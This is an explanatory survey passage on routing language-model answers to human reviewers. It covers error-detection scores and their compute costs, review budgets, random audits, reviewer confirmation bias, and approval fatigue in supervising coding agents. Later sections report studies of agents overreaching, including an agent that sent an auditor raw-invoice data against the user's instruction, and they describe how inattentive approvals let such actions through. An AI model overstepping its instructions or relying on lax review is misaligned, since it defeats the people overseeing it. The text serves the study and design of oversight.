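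Grad Detect can be fairly compared with a detector trained on the same labels but using the model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes its output. Kamat and colleagues tested one that used only the last layer. Its AUROC was 0.76 for the same Qwen model, compared with 0.86 for Grad Detect. Other hidden-state detectors may do better. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on information from a Qwen model of the same size and generation. Their AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.871 with features of 20 sampled answers, 0.884 with token probabilities added, and 0.908 with hidden states added as well. The two studies chose and judged questions differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are not evidence that gradients are better than hidden states.

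Liang and colleagues found that hidden states helped most on confident errors, though the overall gain was small. Models seem to contain some information about their mistakes that output probabilities miss, and a team may not need gradients to extract it.

### Comparing answers with the same confidence

Researchers could test whether gradients add information beyond output probabilities by pairing each wrong answer with a correct one to which the same model gave nearly the same confidence and entropy. They would then count how often the gradient score ranked the wrong answer as more suspicious. A score that added no information would do so about half the time.

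A study would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% at the 95% confidence level. Confident errors are the most important to include and also the rarest. If 3% of a model's confident answers were wrong, finding 780 errors would require checking about 26,000 confident answers.

A team should also score the same pairs by feature length alone and by expected gradient length, computed both for the last layer and for the whole network. If feature length did as well as the gradients, the team could skip computing them. If only the whole-network version did better, that would be the first good evidence for using expected model change to route outputs, and would suggest that the speech result reflected more than odd recordings.

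Researchers should train one detector on gradients and another on hidden states from every layer, using the same labelled answers, and test both on subjects missing from those labels. They should test for unfamiliarity separately, because an answer can be wrong for many other reasons. Using a model whose training data are public, they could select questions on subjects that hardly appear in the data and check whether gradient scores flag them when entropy does not. They should repeat these tests on several models, because a long gradient can indicate an error in Phi-4 even though the pattern in other models suggests the opposite.

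## What each criterion costs to compute

Entropy takes little extra computation because it uses probabilities the model has already produced. A gradient score might catch errors that those probabilities miss, but the question-answering team would have to compute it for all 10,000 of the day's answers to find the 200 worth checking. The criterion that takes the most computation requires retraining the model once for every label an example might have.

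The forward pass, which runs a question and its answer through the network once, is a convenient unit for comparing how much compute each criterion needs. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input to obtain gradients, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts it as about two forward passes. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights in the forward pass, but the backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size, one to find how the loss depends on the layer's input and one to find how it depends on the weights. The second multiplication can be skipped if the gradient for that layer's weights isn't needed.

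The table gives the cost of scoring one answer that the model has already written.

| Score | Extra forward passes | Extra backward passes | Extra memory | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy from the existing pass | 0 | 0 | Almost none | Output probabilities |
| BALD, 50 dropout samples | 50 | 0 | Little | Weights of a model trained with dropout |
| BALD, five-model ensemble | 4 | 0 | Four more sets of weights | Probabilities from all five models |
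| Exact expected gradient length | 1 | One per possible label | Intermediate results and a gradient | Weights |
| Last-layer shortcut | 0 | 0 | Almost none | Output probabilities and last-layer features |
| Gradient for the answer given | 1 | 1 | Intermediate results and a gradient | Weights |
| Ten sampled answers | 10, one token at a time | 0 | Working memory for ten answers | Text |
| Retraining for each candidate | A training run per possible label | Included in the training run | As for training | Weights and training data |

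The figure of 50 dropout samples comes from the BatchBALD experiments on a large collection of small photographs. Kirsch and colleagues used 10 or 100 samples on simpler images. Their network for the photographs had its dropout near the output, so a team could run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last few. A language model with dropout in every layer would need 50 complete passes.

Computing the exact expected gradient length requires a separate gradient for each possible label. For a yes-or-no question, that takes one forward and two backward passes, or about as much arithmetic as five forward passes. With 1,000 classes, it takes as much as about 2,001 forward passes. A 200-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible labels, so computing the exact score is infeasible.

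The last-layer shortcut avoids all of this because it needs only the probabilities and the feature vector. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning*, Khosravani and Zilles (2026) timed a related score that compares an example's last-layer gradient with the average for the labelled examples. Scoring 25,000 examples and selecting 500 took 2.44 seconds with this score, 1.06 with entropy and 3.07 with BADGE, which also picks a varied batch. Such timings depend heavily on the task and the software. In *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues, 2022), BADGE had not finished after 14 days on two of seven image data sets.

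Expected error reduction selects the example whose label should most reduce the model's error on other inputs. The original method retrains the model for every candidate and every possible label. If the team's 10,000 daily questions were all yes-or-no, that would take 20,000 training runs a day. Mussmann and colleagues avoid retraining by using dropout samples to estimate how a label for one input would change the predictions for others. Their main version matched or beat BALD in all 14 of their experiments, but it is still designed to choose which examples to label, not to find wrong answers.

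### A 200-token answer

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, or 3.2 trillion for a 200-token answer to a short question, ignoring the question itself.

Generating ten more answers of the same length takes 32 trillion operations. One backward pass takes 6.4 trillion, a fifth as many, but ordinary generation does not keep the intermediate results that a backward pass uses, so the system normally has to run the answer through the model again first. Computing the gradient then takes 9.6 trillion operations in total, and sampling ten answers takes 3.3 times as many.

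The difference in time is much larger, because a model writes one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read all the weights from memory (*Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, 2025). It uses each weight only once per token, which leaves the arithmetic units idle (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, the model in the example occupies 16 gigabytes, so writing 200 tokens means reading 3.2 terabytes. A gradient computation starts with a finished text, so it can process all 200 tokens together and read the weights about twice in total.

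Generating many answers at once is more efficient because they share each read of the weights, but the chip may still spend most of its time waiting for data. In a case worked out in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a chip generating 64 answers at once does about 11 operations for each byte it moves, though it could do 74. At 80% of its memory bandwidth, it reaches only 12% of its peak arithmetic speed.

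The next table assumes a chip that reads 3.2 terabytes a second and does 400 trillion operations a second, figures in the range of an Nvidia H100. The times are idealised, so real systems will be slower.

| Extra work for one 200-token answer | Operations (trillions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient, with a fresh forward pass | 9.6 | 0.024 |
| Four more models read the answer | 12.8 | 0.032 |
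| 50 dropout passes | 160 | 0.4 |
| Ten more answers, written together | 32 | 1 |
| Ten more answers, written in turn | 32 | 10 |

Fifty dropout passes take five times as much arithmetic as ten sampled answers, but they finish sooner because each pass processes the whole text at once. The gradient's speed advantage over sampling would shrink on a busy server. *SPAD* (2025) reports that generation depends more on arithmetic speed when batches are large, which would bring the ratio closer to 3.3. The ratio might stay above 3.3 because the chip has to read each answer's stored context separately, however large the batch is.

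### Measured times

Grünefeld and colleagues timed their gradient score on one H100 with four language models and questions from TruthfulQA. It was 46 to 107 times as fast as the methods that sample answers. On Llama 2, the gradient score took 0.12 seconds per question, P(True) took 7.14 seconds, and semantic entropy with ten samples took 11.29 seconds. Their version of P(True) samples five answers before the model judges its own answer.

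These times exclude generating the original answer, which every method requires. Ten samples for ordinary entropy took 10.67 seconds on Llama 2, so one answer probably took about a second. Adding that to each method's time gives roughly 1.2 seconds with a gradient score and 12.4 seconds with semantic entropy, which reduces the ratio from 94 to about 10. Grünefeld and colleagues describe the gradient method as a single forward-backward pass but list only the backward pass as extra work, so it is unclear whether its time includes a fresh forward pass.

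Kamat and colleagues found a smaller gap with Grad Detect, their trained detector. For a three-billion-parameter model on an A100, a forward pass took 45 milliseconds. The total was 47 milliseconds with reading off the model's confidence, 68 with a version of the detector restricted to the last five layers, and 92 with the full detector. They put ten sampled answers at 450 milliseconds, about five times as long as the full detector. But their figures for five and ten samples are exactly five and ten times the forward pass, so they probably did not account for generating the answers token by token.

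The backward pass took 38 milliseconds, less than the forward pass, although a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one. Grad Detect saves some of the work by using the gradient of only one weight matrix in each layer. Kamat and colleagues also say that processing 1,000 examples on a model of this size takes two to four hours, or 7 to 14 seconds each. That probably includes setting up the detector, but they do not explain the difference. A team should time the whole procedure on its own system before relying on either figure.

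### Weights, memory and software

A team that uses a closed model through an online service can't compute gradients because it doesn't have the weights. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which is enough to approximate entropy. If a service returns only text, the team can ask the same question ten times and compute semantic entropy from how often each answer appears, but it would pay for ten more answers per question.

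Even when the weights are available, computing the gradient takes extra memory. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes each it adds 16 gigabytes, plus room for the intermediate results of every layer. A program can save most of this memory by adding each layer's squared gradient to a running total and then discarding that layer's gradient. Compressing the weights also saves memory, and Grünefeld and colleagues ran all four of their models in compressed form.

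Systems built to serve answers often have no code for backward passes, since generating an answer doesn't require them. Training software does, but it normally adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch, whereas routing requires the length of each answer's gradient separately. The simplest solution is to run a second copy of the model in training software and score answers there one at a time. The second copy needs its own hardware, and the service must either delay each answer until it has been scored or accept that some answers will be reviewed after the user has read them.

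For BALD, Grünefeld and colleagues ruled out dropout sampling because the developers of their four models had not trained them with dropout. Switching off units in a network that never learned to work without them may damage it, in which case disagreement between runs is a poor measure of what the training data left uncertain. An ensemble doesn't depend on dropout, but it requires training and storing several models. Small networks on top of one frozen model need far less compute and storage, though they share that model's gaps.

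### When an expensive score pays for itself

If each $5 review takes five minutes, $1 buys one minute of a reviewer's time or, at an assumed $3 an hour, 20 minutes on a rented GPU. Using the idealised times above, scoring all 10,000 answers would cost about $0.20 a day with gradients, $3.30 with 50 dropout passes, $8.30 with ten sampled answers generated together and $83 with ten generated one at a time. The 200 reviews cost $1,000.

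A more expensive score is worth its price when

extra errors caught × $100 > number of answers scored × extra cost per answer.

If an uncorrected error costs $100 and the reviewer corrects every error that arrives, even the $83 method pays for itself by helping the team catch one more error a day. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which uses gradients to choose training comparisons, makes a similar argument. Its main computing cost is the forward and backward passes, which the paper justifies by noting that human annotation typically costs far more.

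The calculation changes when a service produces many more answers than people review. With a million answers a day and still only 200 reviews, sampling the ten answers one after another would cost about $8,300 and would have to catch 84 more errors among those 200 answers to justify that cost. Sampling all ten together would have to catch only nine more.

Small gains are also hard to confirm. If 40% of the reviewed answers are wrong, finding one more error in every 200 reviews raises that share to 40.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team would need roughly 150,000 reviews per score, or about two years for each score at 200 reviews a day. In practice, the team would have to judge a score that takes a lot of compute by whether it produces a large improvement on a labelled test set.

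### Two-stage routing

Two-stage routing uses a cheap score to choose which answers to examine with an expensive one. The team could compute entropy for all 10,000 answers, sample ten more answers for each of the 1,000 questions with the highest entropy, and send reviewers the 200 with the highest semantic entropy. Sampling would cost $8.30 a day instead of $83. At a million answers a day, a shortlist of 10,000 would reduce the cost from $8,300 to $83, and catching one extra error a day would again justify it. Jung and colleagues' cascade of judges saves money in the same way.

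However, the second score can't recover an answer that the first left off the shortlist. If 1,000 of the day's answers are wrong and entropy shortlists 600 of them, the other 400 go to users unchecked. The 600 are more than the reviewers can check in a day, but the 400 include the wrong answers the model was confident in.

Using entropy to shortlist answers for gradient scoring makes little sense, because the shortlist would leave out low-entropy errors that gradients might expose. If the team has the model's weights and suitable software, computing one gradient per answer takes little enough compute to do for every answer. Shortlists are more useful for criteria that require sampling several answers or running a large ensemble.

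The team can also fill part of the shortlist at random, for example by choosing 900 answers by entropy and drawing the other 100 randomly from the remaining 9,100. If the more compute-intensive score ranks many of the random answers near the top, and reviewers find those answers wrong, entropy is missing errors that the other score can detect.

A second stage is worth adding only if its score contains useful information that the first lacks. Grünefeld and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about −0.2 between their gradient score and P(True), so the two scores would shortlist largely different answers. The sign is negative because a high P(True) indicates confidence. On TriviaQA, though, the answers the gradient score picked out would have been wrong barely more often than randomly chosen ones, so a team should check that a second score finds errors within the shortlist before adding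 it.

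## How limited human attention changes what should be deferred

Suppose the question-answering team finds a score that works well, improves its model until only 200 of the day's 10,000 answers are wrong, and hires enough people to review 300 answers a day. A random 300 would contain about 6 errors, while the 300 highest-scoring answers contain 60. Reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see, so they correct 48. Of the 152 wrong answers that remain, reviewers read 12 without fixing them, and nobody reads the other 140.

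| How the team uses 300 reviews | Errors reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 6 | 5 | 195 |
| Highest scores | 60 | 48 | 152 |
| Highest scores, reviewers fix every error they see | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| Perfect ranking, reviewers fix 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |

A better ranking could correct up to 112 more errors a day, compared with at most 12 for more careful reviewing. However, the table doesn't count the errors that reviewers introduce. Of the 300 reviewed answers, 240 were already right, and if reviewers wrongly change 5% of those, the 12 new errors cancel a quarter of the benefit.

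### Thresholds and daily budgets

If reviewers fix 80% of errors and never spoil a correct answer, a $5 review to catch a $100 error is worth its cost when the chance of error exceeds 6.25%. The team could send every answer above that threshold for review, but the workload would then vary from day to day. On an ordinary day 300 answers might exceed the threshold, and on the day after the company changes its refund policy there might be 900. A team that can read only 300 a day would leave 600 of those unread.

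With a fixed daily budget, the workload stays constant but the level of risk that triggers a review varies. On the busy day, the team reviews the 300 riskiest answers and skips others that it would normally check. On a quiet day, when only 100 answers are risky enough to justify a $5 review, it still reviews 200 more. The team could instead combine the budget with a fixed risk threshold by reviewing answers above the threshold, up to 300 a day, and using any spare reviews for random checks.

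If a live service sends reviewers every answer that scores above a low threshold, the reviewers may run out of time by noon and leave risky afternoon answers unread. If they can review about 300 answers a day, the team can use recent days' scores to set a threshold that about 300 answers will exceed each day, then raise it if the reviewers are using up that capacity too quickly.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out which cases to review on a limited budget when a classifier gives each case a probability of being positive. If the aim is overall accuracy, the best cases to review are those with probabilities closest to 50%, because the classifier is most likely to get them wrong. Returns diminish as the budget grows, because the first reviews prevent up to half an error each on average and later ones perhaps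 a twentieth.

The best cases to review change if the aim is a high F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms and is common in fraud detection. The best cutoff for F1 is half the F1 score the system achieves. A system with an F1 of 0.8 should label a case positive when its predicted probability is above 40%, and the most valuable reviews no longer centre on 50%. Both results depend on accurate probabilities and perfect reviewers, so they don't account for confident errors.

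### Near-duplicates

A score computed separately for each answer doesn't account for what the other reviews will reveal. After the refund policy changes, 40 customers may ask the same question in slightly different words. The model's answers all get about the same high score, so all 40 go to reviewers. Once a reviewer has worked out the right answer to one, the other 39 reviews mostly repeat that work and use 13% of the day's capacity. If 15% of the next 39 answers in the ranking are wrong, reviewing those instead would reveal about six more errors.

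BatchBALD avoids selecting copies of the same question, which suits labelling but not review. The team could instead group near-identical questions, review one from each group and apply the correction to the rest. It should then rank the groups by total expected loss. If each wrong answer loses $100, an answer with a 3% chance of error isn't worth reviewing on its own. But if 40 people receive it, a single review covers an expected loss of $120, compared with $50 for one answer with a 50% chance of error.

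Grouping can combine cases that need different answers. For example, two customers may ask about refunds in the same words but have bought under different policies. A reviewer should therefore check a few more cases in a large group before applying one answer to all of them.

### When reviews have to wait

Each case that joins a queue delays the cases behind it, so deferring a case causes more delay when reviewers are already busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) accounts for this delay in its deferral rule. In its model, at most one question arrives in each round. A language model answers it with one of *K* levels of confidence, and the system either lets the answer stand or adds the question to a queue of limited length. Experts, who are assumed to be always right, clear some of the queue between rounds. The system incurs a penalty for every wrong answer it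 lets stand, every review, and every round that a question spends waiting.

If the system knows how accurate the model is at each confidence level, it should defer when

error cost × chance of error > review cost + cost of the extra waiting.

This is Chow's rule with a deferral penalty that rises as the queue grows. In the main experiments, the penalties were 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts had a 35% chance of clearing a question in any round. If waiting carried no penalty, deferral would be worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 25%. The waiting penalty raises that threshold to about 31% even when the queue is empty.

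In practice, the system doesn't know the model's accuracy at first and has to learn it from completed reviews. The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, works as follows.

1. It begins by treating the accuracy at every confidence level as zero, which makes deferral look attractive.
2. When an expert finishes a review, it updates the share of right answers at that confidence level.
3. It replaces that share with the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the number of reviews.
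4. It uses these cautious estimates to work out the threshold for the current queue length, and defers the question if the estimate for its level is below the threshold.

Over 100,000 rounds, for example, the cautious estimate is only 15% after 9 right answers out of 10, 68% after 90 out of 100, and 84% after 900 out of 1,000.

Saketos and colleagues measure regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the accuracies from the start. They prove that the algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if every accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and no algorithm can do much better.

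They then simulated streams of 100,000 questions from the answers of two Qwen models on three question sets, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence level. KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD, had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set. On the two mathematics sets, a simpler method that used the agreement score without adjustment was competitive with KL-PBD. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, the simpler method had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+ because agreement was almost uninformative. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time.

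The experts in this experiment could review about 35 of every 100 questions, whereas the question-answering team can review 3. The model also assumes that every review takes equally long on average. If the lowest-confidence questions are also the slowest to review, deferring them will lengthen the queue more than the rule accounts for.

### Errors that nobody sees

The system gets evidence about whether an answer was right only when it defers that answer to a human. Suppose answers at one confidence level are right only 60% of the time, so the system should defer them when the queue is short. The chance that at least four of the first five reviewed answers are right is about one in three. In that case, a system that used the plain average would estimate an accuracy of at least 80% and stop deferring answers at that level, so it would get no more reviews that could correct the estimate. Saketos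 and colleagues found this failure in a version of their algorithm that used the plain average, which is why KL-PBD uses the lowest plausible accuracy instead.

Caution solves only part of the problem. The system stops checking a confidence level once it has proved accurate enough on average, so the confident errors within it stay hidden. After a month, the question-answering team has reviewed 9,000 answers, all from the top 3% of the ranking. The team can't tell from these reviews whether the unread answers contain 140 errors a day or 400.

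Random audits of unflagged answers can fill this gap. The 9,700 answers below the cutoff contain 140 errors, a rate of 1.4%, so 50 audits a day would find about 0.7 errors on average, and none on about half the days. If the audits replace the 50 lowest-ranked reviews, and 10% of those answers are wrong, the team loses four corrections a day and gains fewer than one.

In return, the team learns how many errors its score misses. Over 30 days, 1,500 audits costing $7,500 would find about 22 errors. That would put the hidden error rate at roughly 0.8% to 2.0%, or 80 to 200 errors a day. The auditors have to be more thorough than ordinary reviewers, because if they also miss one error in five, the estimate will be a fifth too low.

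Bodkin and colleagues made a similar calculation for audits of research at AI companies. If 5% of cases are failures, 14 random audits give an even chance of finding at least one, and 90 give a 99% chance. By the same formula, at its error rate of 1.4%, the team would need 48 audits for an even chance of finding at least one hidden error and 317, about a week of audits, for a 99% chance.

The audits can sample some subjects more often than others. For example, the team could sample questions about medicines five times as often as other questions, then count each error found in them one fifth as much when estimating the overall error rate. If the audits show that errors cluster in one subject, the team can send all answers on that subject to reviewers, however confident the model is.

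### Reviewers who see the model's answer

The capacity example assumes that reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the figure could be much lower when reviewers know the model's answer and lack expertise. In the paper's first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question on their own, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered it again. The researchers chose questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right, and they told participants that it was usually but not always correct.

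Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. That was significantly worse than the model's 75%, so accepting all its answers would have worked better. When the model was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 72 of 192 cases (38%). Their 71% overall accuracy implies that they were wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had answered correctly. At those rates, the team's reviewers would fix about 23 of the 60 errors but introduce errors into about 43 of the 240 correct answers, leaving more errors than if they had reviewed nothing.

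The second study gave people more time and let them look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and did about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the participants were right 73% or 74% of the time. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. The same happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that people took support for any part of the model's argument as support for its conclusion.

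Participants in both studies wrote down their own view first and still showed this bias, so asking reviewers to do the same is not enough to prevent it. Showing reviewers arguments for both answers may help. In the first study, people who saw such arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A team could also hide the model's answer. Ten people who did the second study's questions without it were right 73% of the time, and two of them outscored all 106 main participants. Reviewers could answer only the most serious cases this way, with a second reviewer checking any case where the first disagrees with the model, though this would leave time for fewer cases.

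Neither study's participants were told which answers a router had flagged. A flag might make reviewers more sceptical, so the team should measure its own fix rate by occasionally placing known errors in the queue.

### How people respond to approval requests

AI agents often ask a person for permission before they run commands, edit files or send messages. Each request is a deferral, and it can fail if people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

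According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test attention directly, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

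Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Still, if the team's reviewers fixed 13.6% of the 60 errors in their queue, they would correct only about 8. Attentive reviewers would correct 5 from a random sample, so inattention can cancel most of the benefit of a good score.

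People do refuse other kinds of request, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. They may stay attentive to plans because plans are rarer than permission requests and easier to relate to what they want, but they may also reject plans simply because they prefer another approach.

Asking people less often does not automatically make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

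The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fewer requests.

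Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, and requests that did not make a command's effect clear played a part in 31.

Harder work can also get less human checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that, on its public API, people had some oversight of 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people still formally reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no sign of AI use. But between early 2024 and mid-2026, comments per line fell by more than half on those changes and by almost two thirds on changes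 with signs of AI use.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A router trained to treat every past approval as proof that an action was acceptable will learn to stop deferring the actions that people approved without reading.

### Cases that reviewers decline

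Reviewers may also look at a case and decline to judge it. *SEL-BALD* (Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) gives the examples of a doctor who won't approve a biopsy and an insurance agent who decides a claim isn't worth investigating. The reviewer has spent time on the case, but the model gets no label.

Ordinary BALD ignores this possibility, so it can keep sending informative cases that nobody will label. Gao and colleagues multiply the BALD score by the estimated chance that the human will agree to label the case. They then add a second BALD score that measures how much the human's decision would teach the system about when people decline:

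score = chance of a label × BALD for the answer + BALD for the human's decision.

The second term matters early on, when the system has seen few decisions and may wrongly predict that people will decline a whole class of cases. The best-performing version also replaces the estimated chance of getting a label with an optimistic estimate, which makes the system more likely to try cases it is unsure about.

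The researchers tested this on artificial data with simulated humans who always declined one group of cases. Examining a case cost 1 and labelling it cost 5, with a total budget of 450. Plain BALD spent 95% of the budget on examinations, obtained only four or five new labels and reached an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.78 for random selection. The optimistic version spent about half its budget on labels, obtained about 42 and reached 0.99. That accuracy covers only the kinds of case the simulated humans were willing to label.

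This approach suits training better than review. If reviewers decline the hardest questions and the router learns to stop sending them, the model's answers to those questions will reach users unchecked. A declined case should instead go to a specialist, or the system should withhold its answer.

### When the task exceeds the reviewer

A reviewer may be willing to judge a case but unable to. AI assistance seemed to help in a study by Bowman and colleagues, where people and an AI assistant together did better than either alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. The gains may have come from people answering what they already knew and accepting the assistant's answer otherwise. If so, the advantage will shrink as models learn the facts that people now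 contribute.

Better information can help reviewers when the hard part is piecing together what an agent has done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to approve or refuse 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

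| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

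Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, the last two displays each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

The better display takes twice as long as the short description, so a team can review half as many cases with it. If the same rates applied to the question-answering team, it could do about 147 reviews with the full display in the time that 300 short reviews take. The short reviews would stop 45% of the 60 errors, or 27. The longer reviews would stop 76% of the errors they covered, so they would do better only if the top 147 answers contained at least 36 of the 60 errors. The team can therefore spend more time on each review when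 the score ranks more of the errors near the top.

Some questions need knowledge that no single reviewer has. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that a specialist who can't identify the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. For a multiple-choice question, their method picks one option at random and asks the specialist in that option's field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the label records only that this option is wrong.

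With *K* options, and *q* as the share of these questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option, the model's estimated accuracy is

(*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

If there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Each label carries less information than the right answer would, so at 70% accuracy the team would need about 3.9 times as many labels for an equally precise estimate. This method could make random audits possible on subjects that no reviewer fully understands. However, it estimates the model's overall error rate and exposes a particular wrong answer only when the specialist happens to rule out the option the model chose.
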